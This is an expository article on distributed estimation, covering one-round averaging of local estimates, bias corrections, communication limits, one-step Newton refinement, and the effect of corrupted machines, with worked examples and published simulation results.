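# Distributed estimation by averaging local estimates in one or a few rounds, and its sensitivity to corrupted machines

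## The problem: one estimate from data held on many machines

Distributed estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with data spread over several computers. Each computer analyses its own share, and a central one combines the results into a single estimate, such as a mean or the coefficients of a regression. The computers can exchange short summaries but not the data themselves. In the simplest method, every computer sends its own estimate once, and the central one averages them. Other methods improve on the average by exchanging a few more summaries. In their basic form, these methods use whatever the computers send, even if it is wrong, so a large part of the subject concerns how to limit the harm done by faulty or hostile computers.

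### Why the data stay where they are

One reason to spread data over many machines is its size. In *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012) worked on predicting which advertisements the users of a Chinese search engine would click. They had about 240 million observations and 740,000 predictors, some 55 gigabytes in all, and found the problem hard to solve efficiently on one machine. Memory has grown since then, but so have datasets, and moving data is slow in any case. In *Parallelized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zinkevich, Weimer and colleagues calculated that reading a full two-terabyte disk at 100 megabytes a second takes about six hours.

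For hospitals the obstacle is mostly legal, because privacy rules often prevent them from sharing individual patients' records. The research network pSCANNER links 13 sites, including the US Veterans Affairs health system and the University of California medical centres. *D3MI*, a paper on missing data in such networks, notes that pSCANNER has no central repository. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, points out that spreading data out also has an advantage, since a failure at one of several sites does far less damage than a failure at the only one.

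### Local and pooled estimates

Suppose m machines each hold n observations, for a total of N = mn, and all the observations are drawn independently from one distribution. A separate server collects the machines' messages and computes the combined estimate. The target is a vector θ* of d parameters.

An M-estimator finds the parameters by minimising a loss. For an observation x and a candidate value θ, the loss f(θ; x) measures how badly θ fits x. In least squares it is the squared error, and in maximum likelihood it is minus the log-likelihood. The target θ* minimises the expected loss over the whole distribution. Machine i knows only its own observations, so it can compute only its own average loss:

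Fᵢ(θ) = (1/n) × the sum of f(θ; x) over the n observations on machine i.

The value that minimises Fᵢ is the local estimate θ̂ᵢ. The average loss over all N observations is

F(θ) = (1/m) × [F₁(θ) + … + Fₘ(θ)],

and the value that minimises F is the pooled estimate θ̂, the one an analyst would compute with all the data on a single machine. It serves as the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues call its accuracy the "oracle performance". A distributed method does well if it comes close to θ̂ with little communication.

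The main difficulty is that averaging the local estimates does not generally give the pooled estimate, even though the pooled loss is exactly the average of the local losses.

A standard example is estimating a population mean from N = 1,000,000 observations with standard deviation 1, spread over m = 100 machines with n = 10,000 each. The standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error, is 1/√n = 0.01 for a local mean and 1/√N = 0.001 for the pooled mean. In this example, because every machine holds the same number of observations, the average of the 100 local means exactly equals the pooled mean, so the machines can send 100 numbers instead of a million. By chance alone, the farthest local mean is usually nearly 0.03 from the true mean.

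### Bias and variance

Averaging local estimates works less well for most estimates than for the mean, because of bias. The bias of an estimate is the difference between its expected value and the true value. It is the error that would remain if one repeated the study many times and averaged the results. The variance measures how much the estimate differs from one repetition to the next. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

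Now average m independent estimates, each with bias b and variance v. The average has variance v/m, but its bias is still b, because numbers that are all too low by b in expectation have a mean that is too low by b. So

mean squared error of the average = b² + v/m.

More machines shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

The maximum likelihood estimate of a variance shows how much this can matter. It divides the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean by n, and its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. In the standard example, with normal observations and a true variance of 1, each machine's estimate is too low by 0.0001 in expectation. This bias is negligible next to the standard error of the average over 100 machines, which is about 0.0014. If the same million observations are spread over 100,000 machines with ten each, every local estimate has expected value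 0.9. Their average has a standard error of about 0.0013, so it falls about 75 standard errors below the true variance. The pooled estimate has a bias of only one in a million. Zinkevich and colleagues raised this objection to the early theory of averaging, which guaranteed less variance than a single machine's estimate but no less bias.

### Gradient and Hessian in one dimension

Methods that go beyond one average exchange information about the shape of the loss. With a single parameter, one can draw the loss as a valley, with θ on the horizontal axis. The gradient is the slope of the curve at a given θ: negative to the left of the lowest point, positive to the right, and zero at the bottom. The Hessian is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as θ moves. Near the bottom the valley looks like a parabola, where the slope equals the curvature times the distance from the bottom.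 Hence

distance to the bottom ≈ slope / curvature.

A Newton step moves θ downhill by the slope divided by the curvature, which estimates the distance to the minimum. With a slope of 0.02, the step is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.2 if the curvature is 0.1. For the loss ½(θ − x)², the curvature is 1 everywhere, and one step from any starting point lands exactly on the mean of the data.

Local estimates differ from θ* because each machine's loss comes from only n observations. The expected loss has slope zero at θ*, but the loss on machine i has a small random slope there, so its lowest point is away from θ* by roughly that slope divided by the curvature. When the curvature is small, even small random slopes cause large errors, so Zhang and colleagues assume a minimum curvature at θ*. They remark that every consistent method needs some curvature there.

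With d parameters, the gradient is a vector of d slopes, the Hessian is a d × d matrix, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian replaces dividing by the curvature. Unlike the local estimates, the m local gradients at any given θ average exactly to their pooled counterpart, the gradient of the pooled loss. The server can therefore obtain the exact pooled gradient at any θ without having the data.

### What a round costs

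A round is one exchange in which each of the m machines sends the server one message, usually a vector of d numbers, so the server receives md numbers. Broadcasting a current estimate back to all the machines means sending about md more numbers.

In the standard example, the machines send only 100 numbers in a round. With the 740,000 parameters of the advertising problem and 100 machines, a round takes 74 million numbers, or about 0.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Sending Hessians takes on the order of md² numbers, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *A review of distributed statistical inference*. For the advertising problem, a single machine's Hessian would fill about 2.2 terabytes, even if the machine sent only one of each pair of equal entries. That is forty times the size of the original dataset, so practical methods for large d send gradients rather than Hessians.

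The number of communication rounds matters as much as the amount of data sent in each. In *Efficient Large-Scale Distributed Training of Conditional Maximum Entropy Models* (2009), Mann, McDonald and colleagues compared exchanging gradients at every step with averaging the local models once, after training. They trained a model with about a million parameters to predict the next character of a text, using a billion examples on 1,000 machines. Exchanging gradients moved 13,000 gigabytes over the network. Averaging moved only 21 gigabytes but lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 50.1%. The time saved was proportionally much smaller, 215 minutes against 240, because the time each round takes depends on the connections between machines, and these machines were in one cluster with fast connections.

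Hospitals often rely on staff to carry out each round of communication. Li, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized and Federated Models for the Analysis of Clinical Data*, describe networks whose sites exchange results by secure file transfer or secure email, with staff at a coordinating centre updating the estimate by hand. With more than about three rounds, one late site holds up all the others, and the centre may have to decide whether to drop it. Automating the exchange removes the manual work but requires shared infrastructure and legal agreements that can take a long time to arrange. Even the first round can be laborious. In the German HELP study, according to *Leveraging Interoperable Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data for Distributed Analyses*, some of the five participating data centres wanted the analysis script in a software container, while others accepted only plain scripts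 for their own employees to run.

### Corrupted machines

A corrupted machine, also called a Byzantine machine, is one that may send the server any message. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* compares the computers in a system to generals who surround an enemy city and must agree on a plan by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors, who stand for computers that give conflicting information to different parts of the system. Lamport thought a story would draw more attention to the problem. He wanted a nationality that would offend nobody and first chose Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country. He changed it to Byzantine after Jack Goldberg reminded him that Albanians also lived elsewhere.

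The definition covers different events. A machine may crash or stall and send nothing. Faulty hardware or a bad connection may garble its numbers. A machine may also compute correctly on bad data, which Gao and colleagues mention as a common source of abnormal local estimates. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) models this last case by letting the data on a corrupted machine follow any distribution, even one that an adversary chose, and assuming that nobody knows which machines are affected. In the worst case, the corrupted machines collude. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, allow them to know the whole system and the algorithm, and to coordinate their messages. They consider this a real concern where the machines are the data owners' phones and personal computers.

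This broad definition overstates the harm from ordinary faults such as missing messages, which a server can easily notice. But a guarantee against arbitrary messages also covers every milder fault, so nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Plain averaging has no such guarantee, because a single corrupted machine can move the average any distance.

One of the theory's three usual assumptions is that the server is honest, since a corrupted server could report any result. This assumption makes the problem easier than the Byzantine generals problem. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of all the generals, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Here the honest server is the only recipient, so the machines don't have to agree with one another.

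The fraction α of the m machines that are corrupted must then be below one half. Suppose the true mean in the standard example is 0, and 50 of the 100 machines send exactly what honest machines would send if the mean were 5. The server receives 50 values near 0 and 50 near 5, and no calculation on these messages can determine which group is honest.

The remaining assumption, that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution, is the hardest to defend. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Selective Review on Statistical Methods for Massive Data Computation* that practitioners rarely distribute large datasets in a fully uniform and random way. A company can shuffle a big file before splitting it over its own machines, but hospitals cannot shuffle their records among themselves. In the HELP study, diagnoses came from billing exports at some centres and from clinical notes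 at others. The assumption matters even more when some machines may be corrupted, because the server can judge a message only by comparing it with the others, and an honest hospital with unusual patients may look just like a corrupted machine.

### From 2009 to current use

The 2009 paper by Mann and colleagues, usually cited as McDonald et al., is among the earliest studies of averaging whole models once at the end. A year later Zinkevich and colleagues replaced the full optimisation on each machine with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the estimate after each example and needs much less computation. Zhang and colleagues worked out how fast the error of the average falls as n and m grow. Over the following years statisticians added further rounds to remove the remaining error, most influentially through the surrogate likelihood, which approximates the pooled loss using one machine's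 data and gradients from all the machines. In 2018 Yin and colleagues sought the best accuracy any method can reach when some machines are corrupted. Medical research networks such as OHDSI, an international collaboration on health records, now use some of the one-round and few-round methods. Developers of large language models use a relative of averaging called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine their changes at intervals. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) adapts it to very large systems, where hardware failures are routine. *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information* (2026) continues work on the single-round case.

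## Averaging the local estimates once

One-shot averaging takes a single round. Each machine sends its local estimate θ̂ᵢ to the server, which computes

θ̄ = (1/m) × (θ̂₁ + … + θ̂ₘ).

The server receives md numbers and sends nothing back. No machine has to wait for another, and if a few of them crash, the server can average the estimates that do arrive. Zhang and colleagues showed that the machines don't need to find their minima exactly. The average keeps its accuracy if the squared numerical error on each machine is of order 1/N², and they sketched a way to reach that error in time proportional to n log N. Averaging is then faster than processing all N observations on one machine by a factor of at least about m/log N.

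This speed-up grows with m, but when N is fixed, adding machines leaves fewer observations on each. Below a certain n, the average becomes much worse than the pooled estimate.

### The √N limit

Zhang and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of θ̄ is at most of order 1/N + 1/n². The pooled estimate also has an error of order 1/N, so the 1/n² term comes from splitting the data.

The proof starts from the same split into variance and squared bias as in the previous section, now for vectors. With E for the expected value and ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v,

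E‖θ̄ − θ*‖² ≤ (1/m) × E‖θ̂ᵢ − θ*‖² + ‖E[θ̂ᵢ] − θ*‖².

A local estimate from n observations has a mean squared error of order 1/n. Dividing this by m gives 1/(mn) = 1/N. The remaining term is the squared bias of one local estimate. The bound holds because this bias is only of order 1/n, much smaller than the typical local error of 1/√n.

A short expansion with one parameter shows why. Let g be the slope of the local loss Fᵢ at θ*, h the curvature of the expected loss there, e the difference between the local curvature and h, and t the rate at which the curvature changes with θ. The local loss has slope zero at the local estimate, so its error δ = θ̂ᵢ − θ* satisfies

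0 ≈ g + (h + e)δ + ½tδ².

Solving for δ by successive approximation gives

δ ≈ −g/h + eg/h² − tg²/(2h³).

Both g and e are averages over n observations and have expected value zero, so each has a typical size of 1/√n. The leading term, −g/h, therefore makes up most of the error but adds nothing to the bias. The terms with eg and g² are of order 1/n because they multiply two of these small quantities, and their expected values are generally not zero.

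With the constants included, the bound reads

mean squared error ≤ 2σ²/N + Cσ²/n² + smaller terms,

where σ²/N is the large-sample variance of the pooled estimate. The proof also works with any number above 1 in place of the 2. The constant C grows with log d and with how much the Hessian varies, both between observations and as θ moves. It also depends heavily on λ, the smallest curvature of the expected loss at θ*, because part of C is proportional to 1/λ⁴.

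Splitting the data adds little error as long as Cσ²/n² is no larger than σ²/N. Since n = N/m, this means m ≤ √(N/C). If C is near 1, the limit is roughly √N, so there should be no more machines than observations on each machine. This limit is about 1,000 machines for a million observations, and it grows only tenfold when the amount of data grows a hundredfold.

At the limit, the squared bias can be as large as the variance. Li and colleagues note in their review that the average fully matches the pooled estimate only if n²/N grows without bound, which means that m must become small relative to √N. They list two more conditions: the machines should hold roughly equal amounts of data, and observations should be assigned to machines at random.

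The limit on the number of machines is tighter if each machine saves time by making a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over its data. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/N + 1/n^(3/2) for this variant, which allows about N^(1/3) machines, or 100 for a million observations.

### An example: the rate of an exponential distribution

The exponential distribution describes the waiting times between events that occur at a constant rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 per minute, so the mean wait is one minute. The maximum likelihood estimate of the rate from n waits is 1/(sample mean), which is too high on average. For example, sample means of 0.9 and 1.1 are equally far from the true mean, but their reciprocals, 1.111 and 0.909, average 1.01.

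The expansion above gives a bias of about 1/n, close to the exact value of 1/(n − 1). The loss for one wait x is θx − log θ, so h = 1, e = 0 and t = −2 at the true rate. The expansion then becomes δ ≈ −g + g², where g has mean 0 and g² has mean 1/n.

With N = 1,000,000 waits, the results for different numbers of machines are:

| Machines, m | Waits on each, n | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
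| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (pooled) | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0102 |

The standard error hardly changes, because it depends almost entirely on N. The bias, which depends on n, is negligible with 100 machines, equals the standard error at m = √N = 1,000, and is ten times the standard error with 10,000.

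The same numbers apply when data are plentiful and memory is the constraint. If each machine can hold only 100 waits, adding machines can make the standard error arbitrarily small, but the total error never falls below 0.0101.

The problem is easy to fix here. The machines can send their sample means, and the server can average them and then take the reciprocal, which gives exactly the pooled estimate. This works because the sample mean contains all the information in the data about the rate. Most models, including logistic regression, have no such short summary, so the bias must be handled another way.

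### Correcting the bias with a subsample

A machine cannot observe its own bias, but it can see how its estimate changes when it uses less data. Zhang and colleagues built a correction on this. Each machine draws a random share r of its own observations and fits the same model to this subsample. Let θ₁ be the average of the m ordinary local estimates and θ₂ the average of the m subsample estimates. The corrected estimate is

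(θ₁ − rθ₂)/(1 − r).

If the bias with n observations is about b/n, then with rn observations it is about b/(rn). The biases b/n and r × b/(rn) cancel in θ₁ − rθ₂, which leaves (1 − r)θ*, and dividing by 1 − r restores the scale. Each machine can do this arithmetic itself, so it still sends one vector in one round.

The corrected estimate has a mean squared error of order 1/N + 1/n³ if the loss also has smooth third derivatives. By the same reasoning as before, this raises the limit on m from about N^(1/2) to about N^(2/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000 machines for a million observations.

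The correction increases the variance. To first order, a local estimate behaves like an average over its observations. Subtracting r times the subsample's average from the full average and dividing by 1 − r leaves the average over the observations outside the subsample. The correction therefore in effect discards a share r of the data, which increases the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − r).

In the exponential example with n = 100 and r = 1/2, the correction reduces the bias from 0.0101 to about −0.0002 but roughly doubles the variance. With 10,000 machines, the root mean squared error drops from 0.0102 to 0.0015. With 100 machines, there is little bias to remove, and the same correction raises the error from 0.0010 to 0.0014.

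A smaller r increases the variance less but also corrects less of the bias, because a fit to very few observations estimates the bias poorly. With r = 0.1, each subsample has only ten waits. The variance then grows by about 15%, a bias of −0.0011 remains, and the root mean squared error is 0.0016. Setting r = 0.25 does better than either, with an error of 0.0013. The theory suggests making r proportional to √m/n, but the constant depends on unknown features of the problem, so Zhang and colleagues advise choosing r by cross-validation or a similar check.

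They left open whether several subsamples per machine would reduce the variance. The jackknife, an older method of bias correction, suggests that they can. Li and colleagues describe a version by Wu and colleagues (2023), in which each machine refits its model n times, leaving out a different observation each time, and sends

n × θ̂ᵢ − (n − 1) × (average of the n refitted estimates).

This is the subsampling formula with r = (n − 1)/n, averaged over all n subsamples of that size. Using a single subsample would inflate the variance enormously, but averaging over all of them makes the variance approach that of the pooled estimate. In the exponential example with n = 100, the remaining bias is −0.0001. The drawback is that each machine must compute n extra fits. Wu and colleagues proved their result for estimates computed from sample moments, such as the exponential rate, and Li and colleagues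 wrote in 2024 that the method's properties for general losses were unknown.

### Simulations and click prediction

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated regressions with N = 100,000 observations and between 2 and 128 machines. When the linear model was correct, plain averaging was almost as accurate as the pooled fit, even with 128 machines holding about 780 observations each. It was somewhat less accurate with 200 coefficients than with 20. The correction made the estimates slightly worse, as expected, because least squares is unbiased here and the correction can only add variance.

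The results changed when they fitted the same linear model to data that did not follow it. In one set-up, the size and sign of the noise depended on the cubes of the predictors, so the noise was never centred on zero. Least squares is then biased for its own target, and the error of plain averaging grew roughly with m², in line with the squared bias of order 1/n² = m²/N². With 200 coefficients, the correction stayed close to the pooled fit up to 128 machines if r rose from 0.01 to 0.04 as the number of machines grew. In some runs it beat the pooled fit, which is also biased. In a milder set-up, where the outcome depended on cubes of the predictors but the noise was ordinary, the correction helped only at large m.

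The click-prediction data are a harder test, with 235,582,879 samples that each record a search, an advertisement and whether the user clicked. Each sample is encoded in 741,725 dimensions, most of which are indicators for individual advertisements. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a very small penalty on large coefficients and measured its performance on a held-out fifth of the data. They had no exact pooled fit for comparison, so they used ten passes of stochastic gradient descent over the whole training set instead.

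With few machines, averaging did as well as this stand-in or better, with or without the correction. As the number of machines grew, plain averaging got worse and the correction helped substantially. With 64 machines, the corrected average predicted as well as four full passes of stochastic gradient descent, and with 128 it still predicted better than two passes. The best share at 128 machines was r = 0.25, and a wide range of other values also improved on plain averaging.

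With 128 machines, each has about 1.5 million training samples, or only two per parameter. The bound of order 1/N + 1/n² gives little guidance here because its constants grow with d. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the correction is useful beyond the conditions of its theory, but weaker evidence about the distance to the pooled estimate, which nobody computed.

### Confidence intervals

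An error bound doesn't say how the errors are distributed, and an analyst who wants a confidence interval needs to know that. Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, derived the distribution for the case where m and d are fixed and n grows. They proved that

‖θ̄ − θ*‖ / ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ → 1,

where θ̂ is the pooled estimate. The two estimates are thus equivalent to first order. If the pooled estimate is the best possible in large samples, as maximum likelihood is, then so is the average.

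This is because the leading terms of the local errors average to the leading term of the pooled error. The leading term of machine i's error is minus the inverse Hessian of the expected loss times the gradient of Fᵢ at θ*. The Hessian is the same for every machine, and the local gradients average exactly to the pooled gradient.

It follows that √N(θ̄ − θ*) has the same limiting normal distribution as in the pooled case, with mean zero and covariance matrix

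Σ = V⁻¹SV⁻¹.

Here V is the Hessian of the expected loss at θ*, and S is the expected value of the gradient for one observation times its own transpose. A 95% confidence interval for coefficient j is

θ̄ⱼ ± 1.96 × √(Σⱼⱼ/N).

Each machine can estimate the diagonal entries Σⱼⱼ from its own data and send them with θ̂ᵢ, which doubles the size of the message but doesn't require a second round of communication.

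These intervals are reliable only when the bias is small compared with the standard error. In the exponential example Σ = 1, and the interval is θ̄ ± 0.00196. With 100 machines it contains the true rate 94.9% of the time. With 1,000 machines, where the bias equals one standard error, coverage falls to 83%, and with 10,000 machines the interval practically never contains the true rate. The interval has the same width in all three cases, so an analyst could not detect the problem from the width alone.

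Rosenblatt and Nadler also worked out the next terms of the expansion. The bias is approximately a constant vector divided by N for the pooled estimate and the same vector divided by n for the average, so averaging makes the bias m times larger. They warn that removing this bias may increase the variance, in extreme cases without limit. One alternative they mention, proposed by Liu and Ihler (2014), is to combine the fitted distributions instead of the parameters. For the exponential rate, this amounts to averaging the sample means.

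Averaging loses some accuracy at this order even when the local estimates are unbiased. For least squares with a correct linear model and normally distributed predictors, the variance of the average exceeds that of the pooled estimate by a fraction of about (d + 1)/n. With N = 1,000,000 and d = 100, Rosenblatt and Nadler calculated that up to 991 machines keep the mean squared error within 10% of the pooled value. In their simulations with 50 parameters and 10 to 100 machines, linear models quickly approached the pooled accuracy as n grew, while logistic regression and especially other non-linear models could lose considerably more accuracy at small and moderate n.

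### Many parameters per observation

Analysts often add parameters as they get more data, so d grows with n. In that case, averaging is no longer equivalent to the pooled estimate, however large the dataset.

Linear regression shows this most clearly. In *Distributed linear regression by averaging* (2019), Dobriban and Sheng compared the pooled least-squares fit with the best weighted average of local fits. The ratio of their mean squared errors, pooled over distributed, is approximately

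(N − md)/(N − d).

One way to understand this ratio is to count observations. Fitting d coefficients uses up about d observations' worth of information, so the pooled fit loses about d observations, while m separate fits lose about md in total. For normally distributed predictors, the variance of a local fit is proportional to 1/(n − d − 1). The variance of the average is therefore proportional to 1/(N − m(d + 1)), which leads to the same ratio.

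With N = 10,000 and d = 100, the ratio is 0.91 for 10 machines and 0.51 for 50. At 50 machines, the average has about twice the mean squared error of the pooled fit, and its confidence intervals are about 40% longer. At 100 machines the ratio reaches zero, because each machine then has only as many observations as coefficients. The formula doesn't depend on the correlations between the predictors or on how the observations are divided, as long as every machine has more than d of them and the server uses the best weights. With a million observations and 100 coefficients, the formula gives a limit of 910 machines for a 10% loss, compared with 991 from the earlier approximation.

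Predictions suffer much less than coefficients. The corresponding ratio for the error in predicting a new outcome is

1 / [1 + d²(m − 1)/(N(N − md))].

In the same example with 50 machines, it is 0.99. Most of the error in predicting a new outcome comes from the noise in that outcome, which no amount of data removes, so even doubling the estimation error adds only about 1% to the prediction error. Whether 50 machines are too many depends on the purpose. A company that predicts clicks may not notice the loss, while a medical researcher who wants to estimate the effect of a drug would need about one and a half times as much data to make up for it.

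For other losses, Rosenblatt and Nadler found a similar pattern, assuming a linear model and normal predictors. If d/n tends to a constant κ, the average has a mean squared error larger than the pooled one by a factor of approximately

1 + κρ(1 − 1/m),

where ρ depends on the loss and on the noise. It is 1 for squared loss. For absolute loss, which leads to median regression, it is 0.9 with normal noise and 1.83 with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. A common rule of thumb asks for at least five observations per parameter. If every machine meets it, κ is at most 0.2, and with squared loss the approximation gives a loss of up to 20%. The exact figure for many machines is 25%.

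### Where averaging fails

The bias of order 1/n depends on the smoothness of the loss. Zhang and colleagues constructed a loss without it. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

f(θ; 0) = θ² − θ, and f(θ; 1) = θ² + θ for θ ≤ 0, but only θ for θ > 0.

The expected loss is θ² to the left of zero and ½θ² to the right, so its minimum is at θ* = 0, where the curvature drops from 2 to 1. If a machine has slightly more zeros than ones, its estimate moves to the right, where the loss is flatter, about twice as far as it would move to the left for an equal surplus of ones. These errors therefore don't cancel when the estimates are averaged, and the resulting bias is about 0.2/√n, the same order as the local error.

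With 10,000 observations per machine, the bias is 0.002. Pooling the million observations from 100 such machines would give an estimate with a typical error of 0.0008, but the average of the local estimates stays about 0.002 from the truth no matter how many machines are added. Zhang and colleagues call this case pathological, and it is unusual in practice. Linear and logistic regression satisfy the smoothness condition whenever the predictors have enough finite moments.

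Weak curvature is a more common problem. Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, studied smooth losses with a small minimum curvature λ. For every λ below 1/(9√n), they constructed a one-parameter problem in which the mean squared error of the average is at least of order 1/(λ²n), whatever the number of machines. The pooled estimate's error is of order 1/(λ²N). Averaging then has no real advantage over using one machine, and the subsampling correction doesn't fix this.

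Such values of λ are not unusual. When an analyst adds a penalty to stabilise a fit, the penalty often supplies most of the curvature, and the usual theory makes it shrink like 1/√N. With 10,000 observations on each of 100 machines, the threshold and 1/√N are both about 0.001. This is a worst case, however. In the click-prediction experiment, the penalty was 0.000001, far below the threshold for that n, yet the correction helped, presumably because the data supplied curvature in the directions that mattered for prediction.

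Averaging fails when n is smaller than d. A machine with 50 observations and 100 coefficients has infinitely many solutions that fit its data perfectly, because the local loss is flat in at least 50 directions. Software often returns the shortest of these solutions. If the predictors are independent and normal with equal variances, the expected value of that solution is n/d times the true coefficients. With n = 50 and d = 100, the average over more and more machines therefore converges to half the true coefficients. Pooled least squares would not have this bias when the machines together have far more than 100 observations. When only a few coefficients differ from zero, the machines can instead average bias-corrected lasso estimates.

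### How few bits would do

One-shot averaging sends md numbers in a single round. For the mean of a normal distribution with d coordinates, researchers have determined whether another method could reach the pooled accuracy with much shorter messages, measuring communication in bits.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014) proved in *Optimality guarantees for distributed statistical estimation* that the m machines must send at least on the order of dm/log m bits to match the pooled error up to a constant factor. This holds even if they exchange messages over many rounds and can read everything the others have sent. The same lower bound applies to linear regression. It grows almost in proportion to the number of machines, whereas writing down d coordinates to the accuracy that N observations justify takes on the order of d log N bits, however many machines there are. Averaging comes close to the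 lower bound, because each machine can round its local estimate to about log₂ N bits per coefficient without losing the optimal rate, for a total of dm log₂ N bits.

Later work closed the gap for the normal mean. *On Communication Cost of Distributed Statistical Estimation and Dimensionality* (2014) gives a method that uses several rounds and on the order of dm bits, and proves that every one-round method needs at least that many. Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistical Estimation Problems*, extended the lower bound of dm to any number of rounds and found a one-round method that attains it. They also showed that even if the mean is sparse, with all but a few coordinates equal to zero, the machines must send a number of bits proportional to the full dimension d to reach the best accuracy.

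One bit per coordinate from each machine is enough. If the server already knows the mean to within about one local standard error, it can announce a reference point in advance, and each machine reports only whether its local mean lies above or below it. If 69% lie above, the server estimates that the true mean is half a local standard error above the reference point. When the true mean is near that point, this estimate has a variance π/2 ≈ 1.57 times that of the average of the exact local means. To avoid an extra round for locating the mean roughly, the method of Braverman and colleagues has a few machines send their values in more detail, while all the others send bits about the fractional part of their values.

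Cai and Wei (2020), in *Distributed Gaussian Mean Estimation under Communication Constraints*, determined the best possible rate for every budget of bits. For a single mean known to lie between 0 and 1, let s be the standard error of a local mean and B the total number of bits:

- Up to about log₂(1/s) bits, the best mean squared error falls like 2^(−2B), because each bit halves the range in which the mean can lie.
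- Beyond that, it falls like s²/(B − log₂(1/s)), so each extra bit is worth about as much as one more machine.
- From log₂(1/s) + m bits onwards, it stays at the pooled rate of s²/m.

In the standard example, with 100 machines and a local standard error of 0.01, achieving the pooled rate takes about 107 bits in total. Sending the 100 local means as 64-bit numbers takes 6,400 bits. When the estimate has d coordinates, it also matters how the bits are divided among the machines, because a machine that sends fewer than d bits improves the estimate only as much as a fraction of a machine would.

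The lower bounds depend on the distribution. For a uniform distribution of known width and unknown centre, Duchi and colleagues showed that the number of bits need only grow logarithmically with m. Almost all the information is in the smallest and largest observations, so the data on most machines add nothing useful.

For the click-prediction model with 128 machines, one-shot averaging sends about 95 million numbers, or 0.76 gigabytes. Sending one bit per coefficient instead would take 12 megabytes. That saving matters on slow connections, but it is at most a factor of 64, and the rounding makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. Further rounds cannot bring the total below the order of dm bits in the problems where these bounds hold, but they can reduce the bias that averaging leaves, which is the purpose of methods such as the surrogate likelihood.

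## Adding one or a few rounds of communication

With many more than √N machines, most of the error of the average comes from bias, which extra machines don't reduce. A second round of communication can remove most of this bias. The server can send the average θ̄ to the machines, and each can return the gradient of its loss at θ̄. The average of these gradients is exactly the pooled gradient, which for a convex loss with a single minimum is zero only at the pooled estimate θ̂. If the pooled gradient at θ̄ isn't zero, the server can use it, along with some information about curvature, to move closer to θ̂.

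### One Newton step from the average

Huang and Huo (2015), in *A Distributed One-Step Estimator*, proposed the most direct version. In the first round the machines send their local estimates, and the server averages them and broadcasts θ̄. In the second round each machine sends the gradient and the Hessian of its own loss at θ̄. The server averages both and computes

θ₁ = θ̄ − [∇²F(θ̄)]⁻¹ ∇F(θ̄),

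where ∇F is the pooled gradient and ∇²F the pooled Hessian. This is the Newton step described earlier, slope divided by curvature, with d parameters instead of one. In least squares the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step lands exactly on θ̂. With other losses it roughly squares the distance to θ̂, if that distance is small to begin with.

For the exponential rate from the previous section, the step squares the relative error. Let x̄ be the mean of all N waits, so that the pooled estimate is θ̂ = 1/x̄. The pooled gradient at θ̄ is x̄ − 1/θ̄ and the curvature is 1/θ̄², which gives θ₁ = θ̄(2 − θ̄x̄). If θ̄ = (1 + e)θ̂, then θ₁ = (1 − e²)θ̂. With 10,000 machines and 100 waits on each, the average is about 1% too high. The step leaves it 0.01% too low, and the root mean squared error falls from 0.0102 to 0.0010, the same as for the pooled estimate. With 100,000 machines and ten waits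 on each, the average is 11% too high. The first step leaves it 1.2% too low, and a second would bring it to within 0.02%.

Huang and Huo proved that the mean squared error of θ₁ is at most of order 1/N + 1/n⁴, compared with 1/N + 1/n² for the average. Ignoring constants, 1/n⁴ stays below 1/N for up to about N^(3/4) machines, or 32,000 for a million observations. Their proof that θ₁ has the same limiting normal distribution as the pooled estimate covers only m up to the order of √N, but the average already does worse than the pooled estimate there. In one of their simulations, 512 machines each held 512 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The average had 2.2 times the mean squared error of the pooled estimate, the subsampling correction reduced this to 1.2 times, and the one-step estimator matched the pooled estimate.

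They also ran a harder test, a logistic regression with 100 coefficients and N = 131,072. The mean squared errors over 50 repetitions were:

| Machines | Average | One step | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 0.322 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 128 | 1.796 | 0.151 | 0.023 |

With 128 machines, each has only about ten observations per coefficient. The average is then so far from θ̂ that one step removes most but not all of the excess error. If the squaring continued, a second step would reduce the excess to less than 0.001.

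Huang and Huo also let each machine fail to report with a probability of 5%. With 512 machines estimating the parameters of a beta distribution, the one-step estimator had a mean squared error of 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a pooled fit to 95% of the data and 16.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the average of the local estimates. Missing messages therefore did little more harm to the one-step estimator than the loss of the data on those machines.

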